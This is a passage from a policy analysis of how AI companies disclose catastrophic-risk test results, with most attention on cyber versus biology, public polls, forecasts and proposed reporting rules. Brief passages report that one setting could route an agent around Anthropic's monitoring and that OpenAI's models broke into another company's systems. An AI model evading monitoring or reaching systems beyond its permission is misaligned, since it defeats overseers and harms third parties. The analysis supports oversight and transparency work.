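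Defenders can also do more with a warning about cyberattacks than with one about biology. Companies that received Mythos Preview early could search their own software and repair it, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. A few weeks' warning of a biological threat would not be enough time to produce a vaccine. This explains why the cyber response was fast, but it does not justify neglecting biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that governments should begin sooner on biological defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, because these take so long.

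The simplest explanation is that the cyber ability arrived first. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio argues that experts had a much clearer idea of what a dangerous hacking model would look like than of a dangerous biology model. An AI agent can find a flaw, write the attack and launch it, all on a computer. Someone who wants to use a model to make a pathogen still has to get materials and succeed in a laboratory, so the danger is likely to rise gradually, with no single result that everyone recognizes as alarming.

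This fits the record well. One of the most striking biology results, that o3 outscored virology experts on a written test, was public a year before Mythos and led to nothing like the June order. But Mythos Preview had gone beyond test scores and found real flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. As late as November 2026, OpenAI rated its strongest model "Critical" for cyber but only "High" for biology.

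If SecureBio is right, the June order may have no biological counterpart because the biological danger is actually lower, and better disclosure would not have led to one. But this explanation also implies that officials could miss it when the biological danger catches up, because a gradual rise is hard to see without regular, comparable results, and too few of those are public for biology.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the June order will make this worse. They warn of the risk of "governance by streetlight", in which officials regulate the dangers they happen to learn about and overlook those that companies conceal. After the June order, a company that found a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell the government.

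The evidence since then is mildly encouraging. Anthropic, the company the order affected most, published both of its biology disclosures after June. But neither reported the kind of finding a company would be most tempted to hide, a new ability that might have led officials to block a product.

### Biology was an AI priority before the evidence

The events of 2023 to 2025 are the strongest evidence against the idea that policy follows publication. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also defined the most worrying models partly by the dangers they might pose, listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first and cyberattacks second.

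Very little public evidence supported that ranking. Two of the best-known early experiments came out in January 2024, three months after the order. In one, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot. In the other, OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement with GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant.

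Officials had seen private evidence, though. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) recounts that in 2023 the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carried a sealed container into the office building next to the West Wing. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe, along with ideas about targets and the best weather for an attack.

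The briefing was vivid, but it was weak evidence about AI. Casagrande was an expert, so it did not show what a novice could do, or whether Casagrande needed the chatbot. It is also unclear how much the meeting influenced the order, since fear of pandemics was high so soon after Covid-19 and governments had worried about biological weapons for decades.

Biology also remained a priority under a new US president. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan that July proposed defenses against biological threats. Britain's Strategic Defence Review the same year prioritized chemical and biological defense. Biology was thus a high policy priority for years despite little public evidence, and cyber overtook it in 2026 only after a model had done something dramatic.

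In both domains, officials seem to have responded more to a concrete demonstration than to the number of published results. They received some of the most influential evidence privately, as test tubes in 2023 and as warnings from large companies in 2026. Publication still matters because it lets people check whether a demonstration proved what officials thought it did.

Early attention to one risk can also affect which test results are published later. Hersman and Nelson complain that AI companies and governments have become fixated on a lone terrorist with a virus. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but not of whether the same models could help with chemical weapons or homemade explosives, which require quite different technical steps. The policy focus on pandemics led to this lack of results, which may now be helping to keep that focus in place.

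## Surveys, news coverage and expert forecasts by type of risk

Governments ranked biological weapons among the worst dangers of AI before much evidence was public. It is hard to tell whether voters agree, because pollsters tend to combine biological weapons with other threats. They ask more specifically about cyberattacks, false information and loss of human control, and Americans' answers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough ranking of those three.

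### What Americans worry about

In late summer 2025, the polling company Verasight asked American adults, "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" It found that 85% were at least somewhat concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*), 86% about misinformation (*What worries people about AI*, 2026) and 69% about AI dominating humans (*People worry AI could dominate humans*).

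| Issue | Sample | Extremely concerned | Very | Somewhat | Not at all | Unfamiliar with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in AI output | 1,519 | 32.6% | 25.5% | 27.6% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Cyberattacks with AI | 1,509 | 31.8% | 26.2% | 27.2% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| AI dominating humans | 1,509 | 21.1% | 20.0% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The headline figures include people who chose "somewhat concerned", the mildest level of concern. Roughly 58% were very or extremely concerned about misinformation, and a similar share about cyberattacks, compared with 41% about AI dominating humans.

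Anthropic (2026) published a far larger survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. From a list of 20 possible harms, respondents chose those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first (64%), then losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). Each of the other harms worried fewer than half of respondents. More people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than AI "going rogue".

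The share of people worried about misinformation was 86% in one survey and 52% in the other, though the surveys were only about two months apart. The gap probably comes from differences in the questions, so it is safer to compare rankings within a survey than percentages between surveys.

Across the rankings, people fear other people using AI more than AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. AI researchers seem to have similar priorities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of 3,718 researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, while a much larger group named the consequences of people using AI.

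Yet 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. So people may rank loss of control fairly low among their personal fears and still want the government to make preventing it a priority.

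### The missing question about biology

None of these polls' published summaries gives a figure for biological weapons alone. Pollsters who mention these weapons often combine them with other dangers in one question. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) gives the results of a September 2025 poll that asked 2,000 adults whether people could soon use AI dangerously. The question's examples included blackmail and several kinds of weapon, including biological ones. Some 63% said yes, but someone worried only about blackmail would have given the same answer as someone worried about a pandemic. In June 2026, the advocacy group AIPI (2026) similarly combined cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in a question about government testing.

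Surveys of experts can have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, put cyberattacks in the same category as chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave this category more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. The study counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so experts could have given the same answer whether they were thinking of hacked banks or a plague.

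### Trends during 2026

Opinion about AI in general changed less during 2026 than one might expect from the year's news. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Between those two polls, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, admitted that its biological filters had been off and described five worrying cases of biological research.

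Other questions may have been more sensitive to the news, since people can come to see a technology as more dangerous to the world without expecting it to harm them personally. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Neither poll's trend separates hacking risks from biological risks, so neither can show whether a particular disclosure changed people's minds.

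Even strong public concern about AI may not lead to political attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. This weakens the link between public opinion and policy in the distortion hypothesis, because a gap in published test results could mislead voters about a danger without changing how they vote.

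### Does concern follow the amount published?

The polls give mixed support to the idea that people worry most about the risks with the most published results. Cyber risk has the fullest public record, and people worry a lot about it. But they worry just as much about misinformation, even though OpenAI no longer rates its models for persuasion. They worry less about loss of control, although companies publish more about autonomy than about persuasion.

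The poll questions also match the tests poorly. "Misinformation in AI output" includes chatbot errors, which many people have seen, whereas persuasion tests measure whether a model can change someone's mind. Everyday experience may explain the rankings better than published tests do. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, 403 people rated 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Anthropic noted that the most common fears in its survey all had precedents in earlier technologies, such as smartphones and social media.

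Better questions would not fully solve the problem, because five domains are too few to establish a correlation. If a researcher measured publication and concern in all five and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.68 to 0.96. Comparing rankings isn't much better. With three domains, as in Verasight's results, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six. With five, that would happen one time in 120, but a perfect match still wouldn't show what caused it, because the domains also differ in how familiar they are, how many people they could kill and how often they have already hurt someone.

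Pollsters could learn more by asking about each of the five domains every few weeks before and after a disclosure, always in the same words. If concern about biology rose just after a biology disclosure and concern about the other four domains stayed flat, the disclosure would be a likely cause. If concern about all five rose together, general news about AI would be a better explanation. Two polls of about 1,600 people each would usually detect a change of five percentage points, but detecting a change of two points would take nearly 10,000 people in each.

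Pollsters missed an opportunity in September 2026 to measure how a disclosure affects public views of AI risk. Anthropic published its five biology cases on September 10, and at least three national polls on AI came out in the following three weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A separate question about biology, asked before and after September 10, might have shown whether the disclosure had any effect. Pollsters would also have needed to ask about the other four domains for comparison, because other events that month could also have affected opinion. Company leaders called for a slowdown, and President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

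Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, and the first round predates all three of its 2026 disclosures. But if the second round takes place at the end of 2026, after all three, researchers could not separate the disclosures' effects.

### One classroom exercise, many headlines

Counting news stories by type of AI risk would measure attention more directly than polls do, but many stories may rest on the same piece of evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* describes an early example. In spring 2023, OpenAI warned in a system card that GPT-4 could shorten research for people without scientific training. A few weeks later, *Science* ran a news story about an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to explore how someone might obtain a pandemic virus. Within an hour, the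 chatbots suggested four candidates.

Many reports followed, and outlets including *Foreign Policy*, *Vox* and *The New York Times* ran alarming headlines about AI and biological weapons. Before an international summit that November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make such weapons easier to build.

The exercise was very weak evidence because it involved just three groups of three or four students, and no comparison group did the same task with only the internet. A count of articles would have shown a surge of attention, but not how little new evidence there was. The order of events doesn't prove that the headlines influenced policy, since US officials had seen a private demonstration the same year.

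A count of laws would need similar care. President Biden's order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both mention biological risk, but a mention in a long law is very different from a requirement that DNA companies screen their orders.

### How a test result changes a forecast

Forecasting studies can test more directly whether risk estimates depend on published results, because researchers can ask people to assume a result and then estimate the risk again. Williams, Righetti and colleagues did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Between December 2024 and February 2025, participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated this risk under 13 scenarios about what AI might be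 able to do.

The median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The median estimate was five times as high, at 1.5%, on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists on one test, the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists answered similarly.

Most participants expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. These forecasts were at least five years too late, and the participants' 0.3% estimate assumed conditions that were about to change. Secrecy did not cause the error, since the result came after the survey. But an expert who never heard about a result that a company kept private would make the same kind of error.

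A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people change their minds less than they predict. The institute began surveying 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues after o3's virology score had become public. If they had reasoned like the first group, they should have started at around 1.5%, but their median was 0.3%. They were different people and their question differed slightly, but the later question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate. The first group may have taken the virology score as a sign of much more powerful AI in general.

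Forecasters in the later survey expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core laboratory tasks, but about 5% did. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, while forecasters with strong track records predicted 16%. These groups were small, so the difference between them may be partly chance. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and estimated the risk of an outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

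| What forecasters assumed or learned | Real or hypothetical | Median risk before | Median risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | Hypothetical | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | Hypothetical | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong AI safeguards and required screening of DNA orders | Hypothetical | 0.3% | 0.4% |
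| About 5% of novices with AI finish the laboratory tasks, and 7% without it | Real | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| In a repeat trial, 25% finish with AI and 5% without it | Hypothetical | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In the experts' estimates (third row), safeguards and screening removed most of the extra risk. A reader who sees an alarming ability score in a company's report, but no information about defenses, may therefore greatly overestimate the danger.

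Forecasters differed from one another much more than any single result changed their estimates. At the start of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after forecasters learned the trial's result, which supports the idea that publishing results makes estimates more precise. However, they had also seen one another's forecasts, which alone could have narrowed the range.

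*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method for turning test results into risk estimates. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Forecasters need actual success rates for this calculation, but the UK AI Security Institute left them out when it published its result on virus recovery plans.

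Secrecy can affect which forecasts researchers collect. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people estimated the chance of various catastrophes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organizers left a question about biological risk out of the main tournament because of concerns about information hazards. They asked about pathogens in a separate survey instead. Experts and generalists rated a biological catastrophe as less likely than one caused by AI or nuclear weapons.

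### Was the concern about biology justified?

Two years ago, the public evidence gave little support to fears of AI-assisted biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies of whether chatbots helped people plan such attacks. The MIT exercise had no comparison group. The RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024 found no significant benefit. In the fourth study, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for readers to judge the finding.

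The review concluded that the available science did not support popular concern. It also pointed out that planning is only an early step, because an attacker still has to make and release a pathogen. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. Several reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI companies that strict rules might have affected, but others came from universities and an independent research institute.

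Biosecurity specialists disagreed just as sharply. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, which collects interviews from the early years of chatbots, one expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat. Another feared that within a year AI might be very good at creating biological weapons.

Later studies have made much of the review out of date, at least for work on paper or on a computer. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, AI clearly helped. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of people without biology training. Ten with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did longer tasks on a computer. With AI, novices were about 4.2 times as accurate as without it (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.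 In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates also wrote much better plans with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

The skeptics' best evidence still comes from laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on their main measure, though it seems to have helped participants grow cells. Among regular attendees, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the internet group. The trial also showed that people can misjudge a tool they haven't used. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

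A reanalysis suggests that the participants' lack of hands-on skill explains less of that trial's poor results than many readers had thought. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for a step in which they had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 finished, which had made laboratory technique appear to be the problem. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

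Wrong advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This suggests that a new trial would find a larger benefit, but confirming that would require running one. The people in the middle of the process might still have failed at the lab work even with perfect advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

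Hong and colleagues published their trial in unusual detail, but outsiders could not have found this error from the published success rates without the chats and notebooks. Readers of a typical system card see far less detail, so they have little chance of noticing when a reassuring result has the wrong explanation.

### Laws based on secret evidence

Some biosecurity specialists have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. In an online debate about the early studies, a SecureBio employee argued that critics had to take this into account because the evidence had partly shaped the specialists' views. The employee conceded that a specialist who had misunderstood a secret example would still be wrong.

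A critic answered that anyone urging new laws on the basis of secret information must meet a higher standard than usual. The critic wanted such a group to have reasoning and funding beyond reproach, explain clearly what evidence would prove it wrong, and pay informed opponents to examine its case with it. The employee replied that secret evidence is common in security law, where laws on matters such as spying and nuclear secrets often depend on what intelligence agencies know. Another participant objected that governments can invent secret evidence when they need it, citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

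The comparison with intelligence agencies supports the critic more than the employee. In many democracies, selected legislators can inspect an agency's secret evidence and cut its budget if they are not satisfied. They have no such routine power over a nonprofit or an AI company.

The employee also said that only one step in the argument for new laws depended on hazardous information, namely the claim that models without safeguards could already give dangerous help or soon would. By late 2026 there was a substantial public record on that claim, including SecureBio's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Advocates can now make much of their case in public, where critics can check it.

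## Reporting rules that could correct the imbalance

Laws and agreements already govern some of what AI companies publish. The main ones for the leading American developers are California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and the White House accord of September 2026. None requires a company to publish the same facts about all five domains.

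### What the current rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model. They can include all of this in a system card.

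Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The duty to explain seems to apply only to redactions, so a developer that writes a very short summary in the first place would not have to explain what it left out.

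About every three months, these developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law, though an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

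The EU code dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Act gave the EU's AI Office power to enforce them from August 2026. Signatories send the office a full report on each model and publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI signed the code, which covers harmful manipulation, so the office may have an assessment of GPT-6.2's persuasive ability that is not in the public system card.

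New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's autumn 2025 analysis, *California's SB 53*, describes a version that would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

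Both state laws could lose their force. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, though the proposal had not become law by July 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that under the accord companies review their own risks, outside auditors check them, and boards of directors review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

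Deadlines came only in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the dated commitments is to publish their findings. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide the scope of their own oversight.

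The rules also cover the domains unevenly:

| Domain | SB 53 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No domain specified |
| Biology | Expert-level help with a weapon | Yes, in one category with other weapons | No domain specified |
| Chemistry | Expert-level help with a weapon | Yes, in one category with other weapons | No domain specified |
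| Persuasion | Not named | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No domain specified |
| Autonomy | Escaping the control of the developer or user | Yes, as loss of control | No domain specified |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk can include a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model carries them out largely by itself. A model that makes a human hacker far more effective may therefore fall outside the definition. The amended RAISE Act probably has the same gap. A company could also comply fully with SB 53 without publishing anything about persuasion.

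### The same minimum facts for every test

Six remedies could go further than these rules. The simplest is a standard reporting form that would list, for every test, how many tasks or people it involved, which safeguards were on, how well humans did and how uncertain the result was. This would mainly make risk estimates more precise.

The best starting point is STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological question sets. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They wrote sample answers and found that many items need only a few sentences, so completing the checklist should take little staff time compared with running the tests.

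Getting companies to fill in the form may be harder, and a voluntary form would probably have many blanks. Reuel and colleagues designed their evaluation cards to collect what they can automatically from existing sources because, they note, evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that must be completed by hand. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation was available. When the researchers paired developers' reports with outsiders' reports, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test and the developers had supplied none.

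The form also needs a box for "not tested". This would matter most for chemistry and persuasion, where readers currently have to guess whether a company is hiding a result or never ran the test. But a common form can't make the evidence equally good. A 45% success rate at attacking real software reveals more about danger than a 45% score on a biology quiz, even if both forms are complete.

### A public log of redactions

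A redaction log would show whether a company was protecting the public or its business when it left something out. Each entry would give the domain, the kind of material, the reason for removing it, whether the removal affects the conclusion, and when the company will reconsider it. SB 53 already requires a rough version of the first few items.

Redaction practices vary even when outsiders write the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives two examples from METR. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work, but the investigators explained how much the redactions mattered. In a broader report on four companies, METR said that some supporting context was missing but did not mark each cut. Anthropic's chief executive,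 Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule under which companies could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable.

A log takes little effort to keep, but a careless entry could itself be a hint. From the entry "Name of the one pathogen for which the model was most useful", an attacker would learn that such a pathogen exists, so "biological detail" would be a safer description. McCaslin and colleagues show how much a redacted passage can still convey. Their sample question hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but reveals that a good answer included four steps in about 600 words, which gives readers an idea of how hard the question was.

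The date for reconsidering a withheld result should depend on why the company withheld it. A software flaw can come off the log of withheld results once users have the patch, and a trade secret might stay for a year. Biological details may never become safe to publish, but the company would still have to review them again. A company could also cite public safety to hide an embarrassing result, so someone outside the company has to see what it withheld.

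### A promise made before the test

A company could remove the bias that comes from choosing what to disclose based on the results. It would publicly register each planned test, along with the score it would consider dangerous, and promise to publish a rating whatever the result. The details could stay private.

Psychology offers the best evidence that such promises work. Some journals agree to publish a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues of 71 such papers with 152 ordinary ones. In the ordinary papers, 96% of the results supported the researchers' hypothesis, compared with 44% in the papers accepted in advance.

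The promise may not account for the whole drop. Researchers who choose this format may be testing riskier ideas or trying to repeat doubtful findings, which would fail more often anyway. Psychology journals also favored striking results, whereas biology testers may withhold them. A promise that applies to every result should help with both biases.

The promise has to come before the test, not just before publication. Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the results that showed no effect. A public list of planned tests would make such gaps visible. It would also stop a company from implying that it had nothing to report, the excuse that, in the economic models, lets sellers hide bad news.

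A promise to publish all results would help even if companies didn't fully keep it. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, selective publication led readers to estimate that 14.6% of results were alarming, when the true share was 30%. If companies published every reassuring rating but still hid a fifth of the alarming ones, readers would see 240 alarming ratings and 700 reassuring ones, and would estimate 25.5%.

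The main drawback is that companies might plan fewer or easier tests to avoid a bad rating. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring at least one serious test in each domain. Companies would still decide what score counts as dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues want them to explain that choice and state whether they made it before testing. In one of their examples, a hypothetical company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, and the company would run more tests.

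### Outsiders who have seen everything

STREAM lets a company leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that it showed them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about them. This attestation can show readers whether the hidden evidence supports the public summary.

Readers also need to know what the outsider was able to do. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside groups on how fully they covered various points, using a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. A useful attestation would cover all these points, as well as the evaluators' expertise and whether anyone had reviewed their work.

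Recent visits to AI companies show why access matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring, which would have been very hard to discover from documents alone. At OpenAI, investigators had six days on site, could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

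Readers learned from METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed that an informed outsider considered one of the company's public statements too reassuring, and roughly by how much. They could not check METR's reasoning because of the redactions.

Attestation is expensive because few people have the necessary skills, and companies must give them access to valuable secrets. Reviewers may also go easy on a company they hope to work for, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a waiting period before they can take a job there. Companies might invite reviewers only when they expect favorable results, which would bring back selective publication. The paper therefore recommends continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. US nuclear regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, requires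 large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though the audit covers compliance with the measure and not every test result.

These reviews could also create a new imbalance. The paper proposes that evaluators first cover monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. These three areas mostly concern autonomy. The paper recommends expanding to other areas later, but until then, autonomy could get the best outside scrutiny while chemistry and persuasion get none.

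### A fingerprint of the hidden result

A company could also publish a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of each withheld test result, as Anthropic already does for the software flaws it has not yet disclosed. It would write up the full result, add a long random number to the file and publish the file's hash with the date.

The random number is essential because a file containing only a score from 0% to 100%, with one decimal place, would have just 1,001 possible versions, and a reader could instantly hash them all to find the match. The company should also publish exactly one hash for each registered test. Otherwise it could publish hashes of both an alarming version and a reassuring one, then reveal whichever suited it. If it hashed each part of the report separately, it could reveal the score without revealing the methods.

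Publishing a hash of a report costs almost nothing beyond storing the file and the random number safely. It would fit well with SB 53, because an investigator could use it to confirm that the full version a company had kept for five years was the original. But a hash does not show that a report is true, and it does not oblige the company to show anyone the file. It would be most useful with a fixed date for releasing the file or, in biology, for a trusted outsider to inspect it.

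### A private line to government

Companies could use a confidential channel to tell officials about findings that are too dangerous to publish but too important to withhold. This would improve officials' estimates of the risk and give them time to prepare. The June 2026 executive order set up a clearinghouse that serves this purpose for cybersecurity (CGTN, 2026), but biology has no equivalent.

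Rebecca Hersman's proposal for a permanent center on biological and other weapons would help correct the imbalance. To be useful, the center would need a known contact for companies and legal protection like that already given to companies that share information about cyber threats. It would also need a way for intelligence officials to tell companies which AI abilities worry them most, so that companies don't have to guess which test results to send.

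Timing is another problem for biology tests. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft of the June order proposed giving the government access to powerful models for 90 days before release, and the signed version cut this to 30. Officials could run many cyber tests in 30 days, but they could not repeat a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', which had eight weeks of sessions.

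A private reporting channel does not inform the public's estimate of risk, and secrecy about the channel makes it hard to trust. In September 2026, a group of policy advocates urged President Trump to publish the rules for the government's reviews of new models, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government could publish these rules without publishing any dangerous results. Private reporting is harder to justify for tests of AI persuasion, because governments have their own reasons to want to influence the public and could misuse a secret report on how to do it well.

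### One page for each test

The page below combines the remedies for one imaginary model, using invented values. Both ratings follow the same rule. A rating is "above" if the whole uncertainty range is above a danger line chosen before the test, "below" if the whole range is below it, and "cannot rule out" otherwise.

| | Cyber test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Attacking software without human guidance | Helping novices with laboratory skills needed to make a virus |
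| Method | 120 known flaws, all patched before the test | 200 novices doing harmless laboratory work, half of them with AI |
| Sample task | Take control of a test server running outdated software | Keep a harmless cell culture alive for two weeks |
| Version tested | Release version, safeguards off | Release version, safeguards off |
| Result (95% range) | 54 of 120 attacks worked: 45% (36% to 54%) | 24 of 100 finished with AI and 10 of 100 without: a gain of 14 points (4 to 24) |
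| Human comparison | Professionals with one day per flaw: 60% | Trained technicians: 70% |
| Danger line | 30% of attacks | A gain of 10 points |
| **Rating** | **Above** | **Cannot rule out** |
| All tests in this domain | 6 planned, 6 run, 6 ratings published | 5 planned, 4 run, 4 ratings published; 1 dropped for lack of time |
| Withheld as hazardous | 3 new flaws, until users have patches | The steps where AI helped most; next review in 12 months |
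| Withheld as commercial | Software used to run the model; next review in 12 months | Instructions given to the model; next review in 12 months |
| Outside check | Read everything and repeated 30 attacks; fixed fee; agrees with the rating | Read everything but repeated nothing; fixed fee; would have chosen "above" |
| Time to study results before release | 15 days | 6 days |
| Hash of full report | Published on the day the test ended | Published on the day the test ended |

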